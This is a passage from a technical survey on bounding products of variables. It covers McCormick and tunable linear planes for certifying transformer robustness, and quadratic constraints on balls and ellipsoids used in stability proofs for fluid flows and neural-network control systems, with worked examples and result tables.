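In a transformer the coordinates are not independent, because every coordinate of the query depends on the same token. Let the query token be $(t_1, t_2)$ and the key token $(r_1, r_2)$, with all four numbers in $[-1,1]$, and let $q = (t_1 + t_2,\; t_1 - t_2)$ and $k = (r_1, r_2)$. Ignoring the scaling, the score is

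$$(t_1+t_2)\,r_1 + (t_1-t_2)\,r_2 .$$

Each query coordinate can reach 2, so bounding the products separately gives an upper bound of 4. But the first coordinate reaches 2 only when $t_1 = t_2 = 1$, which makes the second zero, and the true maximum is 2. Expanding the score into the four products $t_ir_j$ doesn't help, since each can reach 1 and their separate maxima again add up to 4.

The loss from bounding each coordinate product separately can grow with the dimension. Suppose $q = Ht$ and $k = r$, where $t$ and $r$ have 64 coordinates in $[-1,1]$ and $H$ is a 64-by-64 matrix of $1$s and $-1$s with orthogonal rows. Each query coordinate can reach 64 and each key coordinate can reach 1, so the separate bounds on the 64 products add up to $64 \times 64 = 4096$. But $H$ multiplies lengths by 8, and $t$ and $r$ have length at most 8, so the score $q \cdot k$ is at most $8 \times 8 \times 8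 = 512$, which makes the summed bound at least eight times too high.

The McCormick inequalities can also be loose when a token attends to itself. If a query coordinate and a key coordinate both equal $z$ in $[-1,1]$, their product is $z^2$, which is never negative. The inequalities don't use the fact that the factors are equal, so they allow values as low as $-1$.

Boland, Dey and colleagues (2016), in *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull*, studied how loose the McCormick inequalities can be in general. They considered functions $\sum a_{ij}x_ix_j$ of $n$ variables between 0 and 1, with no squared terms. At each point, they compared the range of function values allowed by applying the McCormick inequalities to each product with the range allowed by the convex hull of the function's graph. Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth had already shown that the first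 range is at most $n$ times as wide as the second, and less than twice as wide if all coefficients are positive. They left open whether some fixed factor, independent of $n$, always suffices.

Boland and colleagues proved that none does. If every pair of variables appears with a random coefficient of $1$ or $-1$, the ratio at the center of the cube is at least $\sqrt n/4$ with a probability that tends to 1 as $n$ grows. They also proved that the ratio never exceeds $600\sqrt n$. This improves on the older bound of $n$ only when $n$ is above 360,000, so the result is useful for understanding the growth rate but not for bounding the ratio in a network of ordinary size.

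In the proof, the loss comes from ignoring the signs of the coefficients. At the center, the McCormick range is half the sum of all $|a_{ij}|$. The width of the convex hull there depends on the ways to split the variables into two groups. Each split has a total, which is the sum of the coefficients of the products with one factor in each group, and the width is half the difference between the largest and smallest totals. With random signs, positive and negative coefficients mostly cancel in every total, but they can't cancel in the sum of absolute values.

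Boland and colleagues also showed when the McCormick inequalities give the convex hull. If each variable is drawn as a point and each product as a line joining its two variables, the inequalities give the hull if and only if every closed loop contains an even number of positive coefficients and an even number of negative ones. A dot product with independent coordinates has no loops, so it meets this condition. In the example with two-dimensional tokens, the four products $t_ir_j$ form a loop with three positive coefficients and one negative one, so the inequalities do not give the convex hull.

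Gupte and colleagues showed how to repair a single loop. At most two further inequalities, each involving all the products in the loop, are enough to describe the convex hull of the function. Writing $w_{ij}$ for $t_ir_j$, the two for the example amount to

$$-2 \;\le\; w_{11} + w_{12} + w_{21} - w_{22} \;\le\; 2,$$

which is the true range of the score. This is hard to scale up. The set of inequalities that would cover every choice of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of variables, and mathematicians do not know all of them.

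### One plane per product

Transformer verifiers that use planes accept the loss from shared tokens in exchange for speed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first one. It bounds every number inside the network between two linear functions of earlier numbers. To prove that a classifier's label cannot change, it starts from the score of the predicted label minus the score of the other and works backward. Where an intermediate number has a positive coefficient, the verifier substitutes its lower bound, and where the coefficient is negative, its upper bound. This continues until only the input remains. If the result is $h^\top x + c$ and the input can move by at most $\epsilon$ from $x_0$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the smallest possible value is

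$$h^\top x_0 + c - \epsilon\,\|h\|_{q}, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1 .$$

If this is positive, the label is certified for every input in that ball.

The method needs a single plane on each side of a product. A score with 64 products and two upper planes for each would have $2^{64}$ combined upper planes. Shi and colleagues always use

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_xl_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_xu_y .$$

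These planes provably have the smallest mean gap of any bounding planes. The other two McCormick planes have the same mean gap, and the choice between the pairs was arbitrary. The formulas take constant time to evaluate, whereas an earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for its planes by gradient descent.

The verifier also uses these planes in the rest of the attention head. For the softmax, it bounds the exponentials with lines, bounds the reciprocal of their sum, and applies the planes to the product of the two. It then applies the planes to the products of attention weights and values.

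Substituting backward through attention is slow because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds for attention layers forward from the input and use backward substitution elsewhere. On a small Yelp model, a purely backward method certified an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the mixed method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds. A purely forward method took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599. Backward substitution is tighter because positive and negative weights can cancel before the verifier takes absolute values.

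The main experiments used sentiment classifiers of one to three layers, trained on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of movie-review sentences. One word embedding could move within a ball, and the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball for which the proof succeeds. Shi and colleagues also searched the vocabulary for the closest word that changes the label, which gives an upper limit on the true radius. On one-layer Yelp models, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius was 0.483 and the upper limit was 1.005. With three layers, the certified radius fell to 0.072, about 7% of the upper limit. On SST, it fell from 69% of the upper limit with one layer to 29% with three. Bounds that used intervals without planes gave an average radius on Yelp of only 0.00031 for one layer and less than a billionth for three.

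These models used layer normalization without the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy barely changed (91.5% against 91.7% for one layer on Yelp), but with standard layer normalization the certified radius was only 0.019. Shi and colleagues did not attempt pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

A fixed plane can be a poor choice even when the coordinates are independent. If $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[-1,1]$, the upper plane above is $x - y + 1$, which reaches 3 although the product never exceeds 1. For 64 such products, this plane bounds the sum by 192, while the true maximum is 64. The average of the two upper planes is the constant 1, which gives a bound of exactly 64.

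### Planes with a tunable parameter

Huang and colleagues observe that a certificate's success depends on the gap at the worst input, which nobody knows in advance, rather than on the mean gap. They therefore give each plane adjustable parameters and tune them for the claim being proved.

One of their two families interpolates between the McCormick planes. In the rescaled variables, and leaving out the linear part that all the bounds share, the lower and upper planes are

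$$ab\,\big(\alpha(\hat x+\hat y) - 1\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad ab\,\big(1 - \alpha'(\hat x-\hat y)\big), \qquad -1 \le \alpha, \alpha' \le 1 .$$

Setting both parameters to $-1$ gives the planes of Shi and colleagues, and setting both to $1$ gives the alternative pair. Every member of the family has mean gap $ab$, and no other plane does, because a plane with that mean gap must touch the surface at two opposite corners, which leaves one free parameter. In the S-procedure, $\tfrac12(1-\alpha)$ and $\tfrac12(1+\alpha)$ are multipliers on the two lower McCormick inequalities, so tuning $\alpha$ means searching over multipliers that sum to one.

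The other family consists of tangent planes to the quadratic bound. Because that bound is convex, each of its tangent planes lies below it and hence below the product. The point of contact $(\hat x_0, \hat y_0)$ provides two parameters, but the plane depends only on their sum $r = \hat x_0 + \hat y_0$:

$$ab\,\big(r(\hat x+\hat y) - \tfrac12 r^2 - 1\big), \qquad -2 \le r \le 2 .$$

For $|r| \le 1$, the interpolated plane with $\alpha = r$ has the same slope as the tangent plane and lies $\tfrac12 r^2ab$ higher. For larger $|r|$, the McCormick plane that slopes in the same direction is at least as high as the tangent plane everywhere on the box. Some interpolated plane is therefore at least as tight as any given tangent plane, so the tangent family could give a better bound only if the parameter search misses the best interpolated plane.

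That search uses ordinary gradient descent. The certified bound on the difference between the two label scores is differentiable in all the parameters, so software for training networks can compute its gradient. A sigmoid keeps each parameter in its allowed range. The search starts with tangent planes at the center of the box and interpolated planes at $\alpha \approx -0.96$, close to the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues.

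The experiments followed the earlier setup, using Yelp and SST classifiers with up to three attention layers and four heads per layer, and perturbing one word. Huang and colleagues drew 20 correctly classified sentences from each dataset, which gave 60 combinations of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST. For each combination, they found the largest certified radius with a binary search of about 15 steps. The table shows the average radius for $\ell_2$ perturbations and how often each method was strictly best. These radii cannot be compared with those of Shi and colleagues, who used different models.

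| Model | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes | Strictly best (fixed / tangent / interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 1 / 20 / 31 of 60 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4 / 0 / 56 of 60 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 0 / 2 / 58 of 60 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 7 / 7 / 17 of 50 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 0 / 5 / 45 of 50 |
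| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 0 / 0 / 44 of 50 |

Interpolation increased the average radius for every model, by 0.5% to 9%. The largest gain under any norm was 10%, for one-layer Yelp models with $\ell_1$ perturbations. One of the two tunable methods was strictly best in 285 of the 330 cases in the table (86%). According to the paper's introduction, the method can verify 85% of previously unverifiable instances, but the measurements support only a larger radius in that share of cases.

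The fixed planes did best on one-layer SST models. With $\ell_1$ perturbations, they were best in 22 of the 50 cases, interpolation in 21, and tangent planes in none. The average radius for tangent planes was 8% below that for the fixed planes. The interpolated family includes the fixed planes, so a perfect search over it would do at least as well as they do. Huang and colleagues attribute interpolation's worse results to the optimization problem, which is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution.

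Because of the search, the tunable methods also took longer, up to 100 seconds per instance for a three-layer network at one fixed radius, compared with up to 21 for the fixed planes. The tuned planes also produced narrower intervals for the dot products inside the network, and their advantage grew from layer to layer. This is consistent with the gap formula, since tighter planes in one layer reduce the half-widths $a$ and $b$ in the next, where the gap is proportional to $ab$.

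### The same planes by way of ReLU

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the interpolated planes by a different route. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the two upper McCormick planes. The tightest bound they give together is the smaller of the two, which equals

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2) .$$

Verifiers for ordinary networks have well-tested linear bounds for ReLU, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge \theta x$ for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Substituting this bound gives the upper bound $(1-\theta)U_1 + \theta U_2$, an interpolated plane with $\alpha' = 2\theta - 1$. The construction adds no new planes, but it extends two existing strategies for choosing the slope of a ReLU bound to dot products.

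The quicker strategy computes the range of $U_1 - U_2$ and sets $\theta$ to 0 if the negative part is longer and to 1 if the positive part is longer. For products, $U_1 - U_2 = 2ab(\hat x - \hat y)$ in the rescaled variables, so the range over the box is always $[-4ab, 4ab]$ and neither part is longer. The rule can select one plane only if the verifier computes a tighter range than the two intervals give, for example by using the fact that query and key depend on the same input. The slower strategy tunes every $\theta$ with the optimizer Adam and stops as soon as the certificate succeeds.

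Liu and colleagues tested both the rule and the optimizer on Yelp and SST classifiers with one, two, three and six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. Each of the ten models had 140 tasks, all with $\ell_1$ perturbations of one word. With one layer, the results were close to those of the fixed planes. With six layers, the certified radius in the best individual cases was 1.8 times as large for the rule and 3.6 times as large for the optimizer. The largest improvement in any individual case on TinyBERT was about 2.7 times. The rule did worse than the fixed planes on a few tasks with six-layer Yelp models and TinyBERT, and the optimizer did worse on one task.

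Finding the radius for a six-layer SST model took 11 seconds on average with the fixed planes, 13 with the rule and 974 with the optimizer. Across all models, the optimizer was 33 to 97 times slower, partly because it starts at random values of $\theta$. In one run, the certified margin, the lower bound on the difference between the label scores, began well below that of the fixed planes and took about 600 steps to overtake it.

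A smaller test compared tuning the planes with improvements elsewhere in the attention head. On the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, tuning the planes raised the certified margin by an average of 0.46%. A tighter softmax bound, which Dennis Wei and colleagues published in 2023, raised it by 1.18%. Using both raised it by 1.61%, almost the sum of the separate gains.

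## Constraints on a ball or ellipsoid, and stability proofs that use them

A box suits a verifier that tracks an interval for each signal. Stability proofs instead use a function of the system's whole state, $V = x^\top P x$, and the states where $V$ stays below a given value form an ellipsoid. Researchers who study fluid flow therefore derived quadratic constraints for products on balls and ellipsoids.

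### Quadratic terms in fluid flow

A moving fluid carries its own velocity along with it, so the equations of fluid motion contain the velocity multiplied by its own gradient. Goulart and Chernyshenko (2011), in *Global Stability Analysis of Fluid Flows using Sum-of-Squares*, write the flow as a sum of fixed patterns whose amplitudes change over time. The amplitudes, collected in a state vector $x$, obey

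$$\dot x = Ax + N(x), \qquad N_i(x) = x^\top Q_i x ,$$

so every nonlinear term is a sum of products of two amplitudes. The practical question is how large a disturbance a smooth flow can take before it turns turbulent. In these equations, that is the size of the region of attraction, the set of starting points from which $x$ returns to zero.

Goulart and Chernyshenko searched for a polynomial $V$ such that both $V$ and $-\dot V$ are sums of squares. In their example, this proved stability up to a Reynolds number about seven times the limit from the classical energy method. The Reynolds number, Re, measures inertia relative to viscosity, and flows become less stable as it rises. The method slows down sharply as variables are added, because a polynomial of degree $2d$ in $n$ variables needs a matrix with $(n+d)!/(n!\,d!)$ rows, and the work per solver step grows with the cube of that number.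 For $d = 2$, nine variables give 55 rows and a hundred give 5,151, so each step takes about 800,000 times as much work.

Quadratic constraints discard most of the detail in $N$ and keep only a few inequalities between $x$ and $w = N(x)$. Kalur, Mushtaq and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Regions of Attraction for Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints*, compared the run times of this approach and sum-of-squares on a laptop. Going from a four-state to a nine-state flow model raised the sum-of-squares time from about two minutes to 16 hours, and the quadratic-constraint time from 3 seconds to 63. Large models remain hard for both approaches. Kalur, Seiler and Hemati (2020), in *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints*, report that the computation needed for their semidefinite programs grows like $n^6$ with general-purpose solvers.

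### Energy conservation, and why products in a transformer lack it

The quadratic terms of these flow models satisfy

$$x^\top N(x) = 0 \qquad \text{for every } x .$$

Goulart and Chernyshenko obtain this identity by integrating by parts, using the fact that the fluid is incompressible and has zero velocity at the boundary. Physically, the quadratic terms move energy between flow patterns without creating or destroying any. With $w = N(x)$, the identity becomes the quadratic constraint $x^\top w = 0$. Because this constraint is an equality, its multiplier can have either sign.

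This constraint has no $w^2$ term, but it can cancel the term that causes trouble in a global proof. For $V = |x|^2$, the derivative is $2x^\top Ax + 2x^\top w$, and the second part vanishes. If $A + A^\top$ is negative definite, every trajectory returns to zero. Kalur and colleagues applied this to the Waleffe–Kim–Hamilton model, a four-state model of shear flow. Two of its states, $u$ and $v$, contribute

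$$-\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{Re}}\,u^2 + uv - \frac{\mu}{\mathrm{Re}}\,v^2$$

to half the derivative, and the other two contribute only negative squares. The expression is negative for all nonzero $u$ and $v$ exactly when $\mathrm{Re} < 2\sqrt{\lambda\mu}$. For $\lambda = \mu = 10$ the limit is 20, which is what the semidefinite program found and what Waleffe had reported earlier. For $\lambda = \mu = 1$ it is 2. Above the limit, energy conservation alone proves nothing, because the program then has no choice of $P$ except a multiple of the identity matrix.

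*Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities* (Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition to $x^\top S\,N(x) = 0$ for some matrix $S$. The left side is a cubic polynomial in $x$ whose coefficients are linear in $S$, so every suitable $S$ can be found by solving one linear equation per cubic monomial. If a symmetric positive definite $S$ solves them all, the derivative of $V = x^\top S x$ has no cubic terms. A global proof with a quadratic $V$ needs this cancellation because cubic terms dominate far from the origin and change sign when $x$ does. Such a proof establishes a trapping region, a bounded set that every trajectory approaches and no trajectory leaves. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (Liao, Heide and colleagues, 2024) had already computed such regions for systems of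 up to about 100 states under the original condition, where $S = I$.

Products in general have no such balance. Take the system from the discussion of global constraints,

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 .$$

Here $x^\top S N(x) = s_{11}x_1^2x_2 + s_{21}x_1x_2^2$, which vanishes for all $x$ only if $s_{11} = 0$. This is impossible because $S$ is positive definite and so has no zeros on its diagonal. Adding $-x_1^2$ to the second equation would make the expression vanish for $S = I$, since $x_1\cdot x_1x_2 - x_2\cdot x_1^2 = 0$.

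For a bilinear gate, $W_o[(W_g z)\odot(W_v z)]$, with tokens of dimension 64, a symmetric $S$ has 2,080 free entries and must satisfy 45,760 equations. If the gate has at least as many hidden coordinates as the token, only $S = 0$ satisfies them for almost every choice of weights, and nothing in ordinary training steers the weights toward the exceptions. Conservation applies even less to a query-key score, which is a single number that enters a softmax, not a rate of change of the tokens it came from. The useful part of the flow literature for attention and gates is therefore its local constraints.

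### The Cauchy–Schwarz constraint

Let $\varphi(x) = x^\top Q x$ be any quadratic function with no linear or constant terms, and let the state lie in the ellipsoid $x^\top E x \le \alpha^2$, where $E$ is positive definite. The matrix $E$ sets the shape of the ellipsoid and $\alpha$ its size. With $y = E^{1/2}x$, the function is the dot product of two vectors,

$$\varphi(x) = y^\top\big(E^{-1/2}QE^{-1/2}\,y\big),$$

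and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its square by the product of their squared lengths. The first squared length is $x^\top E x \le \alpha^2$, and the second is $x^\top QE^{-1}Qx$. Hence

$$\varphi(x)^2 \le \alpha^2\, x^\top Q E^{-1} Q\, x \qquad \text{on the ellipsoid.}$$

Kalur, Mushtaq and colleagues proved this form, which generalizes a constraint on balls from *An input-output inspired method for permissible perturbation amplitude*. As a constraint on $x$ and $w = \varphi(x)$, it has coefficient $-1$ on $w^2$, a term that no global constraint on a product can provide. In 2020, Kalur and colleagues had used a cruder bound on a ball of radius $R$, $\varphi^2 \le \rho^2R^2|x|^2$, where $\rho$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $Q$. This bound grows with every coordinate of the state, including those that do not appear in $\varphi$.

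The derivation covers a query-key score directly. Let two different tokens satisfy $|z_i|^2 + |z_j|^2 \le \alpha^2$. For the score $s = z_i^\top M z_j$, the constraint becomes

$$s^2 \le \frac{\alpha^2}{4}\Big(|M^\top z_i|^2 + |M z_j|^2\Big).$$

For a single product $w = x_1x_2$ on the unit disc, the constraint is $w^2 \le \tfrac14(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1/\sqrt2$, both sides equal $\tfrac14$. At $(0, 1)$, the product is zero, but the constraint allows any $w$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A different ellipsoid would not remove this looseness, because the right side is zero only where $Qx = 0$, while $\varphi$ is also zero at many other points when $Q$ has eigenvalues of both signs.

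### Valley and cross-product constraints

Liao and colleagues call the directions in which $\varphi = 0$ valleys, after the shape of the graph of $\varphi^2$, and derive constraints that are tight there. Suppose $\varphi(x) = (c_1^\top x)(c_2^\top x)$. On the ellipsoid, the first factor satisfies $(c_1^\top x)^2 \le \alpha^2\, c_1^\top E^{-1}c_1$, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Multiplying both sides by the square of the other factor gives

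$$(c_1^\top x)^2 (c_2^\top x)^2 \le \alpha^2\,(c_1^\top E^{-1} c_1)\,(c_2^\top x)^2 ,$$

and exchanging $c_1$ and $c_2$ gives a second constraint. On the unit disc, these are $w^2 \le x_2^2$ and $w^2 \le x_1^2$. At $(0,1)$, the second forces $w = 0$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1/\sqrt2$, however, they allow $|w|$ up to $0.71$, where Cauchy–Schwarz gives the exact $0.5$, so a proof benefits from having all three.

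A quadratic function factors in this way, with independent $c_1$ and $c_2$, exactly when $Q$ has one positive eigenvalue, one negative eigenvalue and otherwise zeros. Liao and colleagues also treat the case of two positive eigenvalues and one negative, where $\varphi = (c_1^\top x)(c_2^\top x) + (c_3^\top x)^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\varphi^2 = (c_1^\top x)^2(c_2^\top x)^2 + \big(2\varphi - (c_3^\top x)^2\big)(c_3^\top x)^2 .$$

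The valley constraint handles the first term, and the largest value of $2\varphi - (c_3^\top x)^2$ on the ellipsoid, which is an eigenvalue, handles the second.

A query-key score with 64-dimensional queries and keys can have 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, so neither version applies to the whole score, but both apply to each of its 64 coordinate products. Bounding just one factor still works for the sum. Since $|z_i| \le \alpha$, the score satisfies $s^2 \le \alpha^2|Mz_j|^2$, and likewise $s^2 \le \alpha^2|M^\top z_i|^2$.

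When one signal appears in several products, those products cannot vary independently. The cross-product constraint uses this for pairs such as $w_p = x_ix_j$ and $w_q = x_ix_k$ with $j \ne k$. Because $2x_jx_k \le (x_j + x_k)^2$ and $2x_jx_k \ge -(x_j - x_k)^2$,

$$-x_i^2(x_j - x_k)^2 \;\le\; 2\,w_pw_q \;\le\; x_i^2(x_j+x_k)^2 .$$

Both outer expressions are quartic, but replacing one of their squared factors with its maximum on the ellipsoid makes them quadratic. Either factor can be replaced, so each pair of products gets four constraints. On the unit ball, one of them is $2w_pw_q \le (x_j+x_k)^2$. *Regional Stability Analysis of Transitional Fluid Flows* had introduced a special case for states in a box. A cross-product constraint does not limit either product alone, since $w_p can be arbitrarily large when $w_q$ is zero, so it is useful only with the other constraints. Pairs with a shared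 factor are common in attention because one query multiplies many keys.

### The stability theorem

Let $\dot x = Ax + Bw$, where $w$ contains the products and the inequalities $q_i(x,w) \ge 0$ hold on the ellipsoid $x^\top Ex \le \alpha^2$. The theorem, in the form that Liao and colleagues use, asks for a matrix $P$, multipliers $\xi_i \ge 0$ and a radius $r$ that satisfy two conditions. The first is the S-procedure inequality from the discussion of global constraints: the derivative of $V = x^\top Px$ plus $\sum_i \xi_i\,q_i(x,w)$ is at most $-\epsilon|x|^2$ for all $x$ and $w$. The second compares three quadratic functions:

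$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\,x^\top E x \;\le\; x^\top P x \;\le\; \frac{1}{r^2}\,|x|^2 \qquad \text{for all } x .$$

If both hold, every trajectory that starts in the ball of radius $r$ converges to zero.

The S-procedure inequality shows that $V$ decreases, but only while the state is inside the ellipsoid, because the constraints hold only there. The other condition is needed to show that the state stays there. Its left half means that the level set $\{V \le 1\}$ lies inside the ellipsoid, and its right half means that the ball of radius $r$ lies inside the level set.

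If a state starts with $V < 1$, then $V$ stays below 1. Suppose instead that $V$ reaches 1, for the first time at $T$. Up to $T$ the state stays in the level set, and hence in the ellipsoid, so the constraints hold and $V$ does not increase. So $V$ at time $T$ is at most its starting value, which is below 1, a contradiction. Kalur, Seiler and Hemati give this argument for balls. Without this argument, the stability proof would only assume that the state stays where the constraints are valid.

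The two-state system above shows why the proof needs the level-set condition. The function $V = 0.1x_1^2 + x_2^2$ decreases everywhere in the ball of radius 5 except at the origin, but trajectories that start in the ball can still leave it. From $(3, 3.9)$, at a distance of 4.9 from the origin, $x_1$ grows to about 14 by the time $x_2$ has fallen to 1. The state is then far outside the ball, and $V$ has risen from 16.1 to 20.5. The theorem covers only the largest level set that fits in the ball, which reaches to $|x_2| = 1.58$. In this system the state later returns to the ball, but constraints that hold only in the ball cannot prove that it will.

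A certificate for a transformer has no time variable, but its proof must still show that the bounding set contains every value the signals take for admissible inputs.

For fixed $E$ and $\alpha$, the search for the largest $r$ is a semidefinite program. Choosing $\alpha$ involves a trade-off, because a small ellipsoid can contain only a small level set, while a large one makes the constraints too loose for any multipliers to work. Kalur and colleagues therefore solve the program on a grid of $\alpha$ values, starting with a ball, then set $E$ to the resulting $P$ and repeat. The certified radius cannot shrink when they do this. The old level set lies inside the old ellipsoid, so using it as the new ellipsoid only tightens the Cauchy–Schwarz constraints, and the old solution remains valid.

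### A worked example

For the same system, take $V = |x|^2$ and the ball $|x| \le R$, so that the level set and the bounding set coincide. With $w = x_1x_2$, half the derivative of $V$ is

$$-x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_1w .$$

Add the Cauchy–Schwarz constraint $\tfrac{R^2}{4}(x_1^2+x_2^2) - w^2 \ge 0$ with multiplier $\xi$. Since $x_1w - \xi w^2$ is at most $x_1^2/(4\xi)$ for every $w$, the sum is at most

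$$\Big(-1 + \frac{\xi R^2}{4} + \frac{1}{4\xi}\Big)x_1^2 + \Big(-1 + \frac{\xi R^2}{4}\Big)x_2^2 .$$

The best multiplier is $\xi = 1/R$, which makes the coefficient of $x_1^2$ equal to $-1 + R/2$. The proof therefore succeeds exactly when $R < 2$.

At $R = 2$, the coefficient of $x_2^2$ is still $-\tfrac12$, so there is slack in that direction. The valley constraint $w^2 \le R^2x_2^2$ can use it. With multiplier $\tfrac14$ on Cauchy–Schwarz and $\tfrac18$ on the valley constraint, the two coefficients become

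$$\frac{R^2}{16} - \frac13 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3R^2}{16} - 1 ,$$

and both are negative exactly when $R < 4/\sqrt3 \approx 2.31$. No other multipliers reach further. The valley constraint alone also stops at 2, so the improvement comes from combining the two. The other valley constraint, $w^2 \le R^2x_1^2$, adds nothing here.

Using the true product instead of the constraints shows how conservative they are. Half the derivative of $V$ is then $-|x|^2 + x_1^2x_2$. On a circle of radius $r$, the term $x_1^2x_2$ is largest at $x_2 = r/\sqrt3$, where it equals $2r^3/(3\sqrt3)$. This is less than $r^2$ when $r < 3\sqrt3/2 \approx 2.60$, so that is the exact limit for this $V$, although the system actually converges from every starting point.

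Both equations keep their form when $x_1$ is rescaled, so the same calculation works with a different weight on $x_1^2$, using $V = px_1^2 + x_2^2$ on the matching ellipse. A small $p$ stretches the certified set arbitrarily far along the $x_1$ axis, but the limit on $|x_2|$ stays at $2.31$ with the two constraints and $2.60$ with the exact product.

*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives three reasons why a certified region is smaller than the true one in systems with a product of state and input. The proof lets the product take any value that its constraints allow, uses only quadratic $V$, and confines the region to an ellipsoid chosen beforehand. In the example, the first reason accounts for the difference between 2.31 and 2.60, and the restriction to quadratic $V$ accounts for the much larger loss beyond 2.60.

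### Certified regions in published examples

Liao and colleagues tested their constraints on two systems, using balls as bounding sets throughout. In the first,

$$\dot x = \begin{bmatrix} -50 & -16 \\ 13 & -9 \end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix} 13.8 \\ 5.5 \end{bmatrix}x_1x_2 ,$$

simulated trajectories put the largest ball of converging starting points at a radius of about 4.95. Cauchy–Schwarz alone certified 2.74, and adding the two valley constraints raised this to 3.52, or 71% of the simulated value.

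Their second system has three states and several quadratic terms. In simulation, one starting point at a distance of 2.43 does not converge, so no ball with a radius larger than 2.43 can guarantee convergence.

| Constraints in the proof | Number | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 9 | 0.717 |
| with cross-product | 63 | 0.790 |
| with three-eigenvalue valley | 13 | 0.849 |
| with two-eigenvalue valley | 19 | 1.204 |
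| with both kinds of valley | 23 | 1.337 |
| with everything | 77 | 1.337 |

The valley constraints nearly doubled the radius and required 14 extra inequalities. The 54 cross-product constraints helped a little on their own, but not at all when both kinds of valley constraint were present. Liao and colleagues caution that another system could behave differently. They left out the four-state shear-flow model because their constraints improved its result only slightly.

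The earlier flow papers compare their results on that model. *Regional Stability Analysis* treats the axis lengths of its ellipsoids as unknowns in the program and bounds products of two nonlinear terms. With all the model's constants set to 1, it compares its certified radii with those of two earlier methods and with a limit from simulation.

| Reynolds number | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
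| *An input-output inspired method* (balls) | 0.0383 | 0.0063 | 0.0021 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| Kalur and colleagues (ellipsoids) | 0.100 | 0.0232 | 0.0100 | 0.0054 | 0.0034 |
| *Regional Stability Analysis* | 0.120 | 0.0282 | 0.0121 | 0.0076 | 0.0049 |
| Limit from simulation | 0.221 | 0.0480 | 0.0215 | 0.0124 | 0.0081 |

Replacing balls with ellipsoids brought the largest improvement. At a Reynolds number of 25, the method with balls certified 7% of the simulated limit and the first method with ellipsoids certified 42%. The further refinements raised this to 60%. The advantage of ellipsoids grew with the Reynolds number, from a factor of 2.6 to nearly 6. On a nine-state model of flow between two plates, *Regional Stability Analysis* improved on the earlier ellipsoids by 38% on average, but there was no simulated limit to compare with.

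Kalur, Mushtaq and colleagues compared their results with those of two slower methods. The sum-of-squares radii were on average about 2.5 times as large as theirs on the four-state model and 6 times as large on the nine-state model. Direct-adjoint looping, which uses the exact equations to search for the smallest disturbance that destabilizes the flow, gave radii about 3.5 and 23 times as large. The researchers describe their estimates as the same order of magnitude as the alternatives, but a factor of 23 is more than an order of magnitude. The gap was wider for nine states than for four, so it may be wider still for layers with thousands of coordinates.

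### Products in systems with neural networks

Shah and Cortés apply the same kind of proof to systems that contain neural networks. The networks are part of the model of the plant, the system under control, and describe how the control input enters its dynamics. The model multiplies some of the networks' outputs by the state. The slope bounds on the activation functions hold everywhere, but the constraint on the products holds only while the state stays in a chosen set $\mathcal Z$. A semidefinite program then produces the controller and an ellipsoid inside $\mathcal Z$ that no trajectory leaves.

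Their example has four states, two inputs and small ReLU networks, with $\mathcal Z$ given as the ball of radius 0.08. They measure the size of the certified region $\{z^\top P^{-1}z \le 1\}$ by the trace of $P$, which they report as 0.196. If this region lies inside a four-dimensional ball of radius 0.08, the trace can be at most $4 \times 0.08^2 = 0.026$, so the two figures are inconsistent. They would be consistent if 0.08 were the squared radius, making the radius about 0.28. Even then, the guarantee covers only a small neighborhood of the equilibrium. The products cause this restriction, since the slope bounds on the activation functions hold for inputs of any size.

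## Lifted variables: semidefinite bounds on the query-key score

The McCormick inequalities bound each product in a query-key score separately, while the Cauchy–Schwarz constraint bounds only their sum. Semidefinite relaxations give each product its own variable and constrain the variables jointly.

Let the query token be $z_i = \bar z_i + B_i u$ and the key token $z_j = \bar z_j + B_j u'$. The bars mark the original tokens, $u$ and $u'$ are the perturbations, and the matrices $B_i$ and $B_j$ set the shape of the perturbed sets, so that a ball of $u$ values becomes an ellipsoid of tokens. Multiplying out $s = z_i^\top M z_j$ gives

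$$s = \bar z_i^\top M \bar z_j + p^\top u + r^\top u' + u^\top Q\,u',$$

with $p = B_i^\top M\bar z_j$, $r = B_j^\top M^\top \bar z_i$ and $Q = B_i^\top M B_j$. The first term is the original score, and the next two are linear in one perturbation each. Only the bilinear term $u^\top Qu'$ makes the problem nonconvex.

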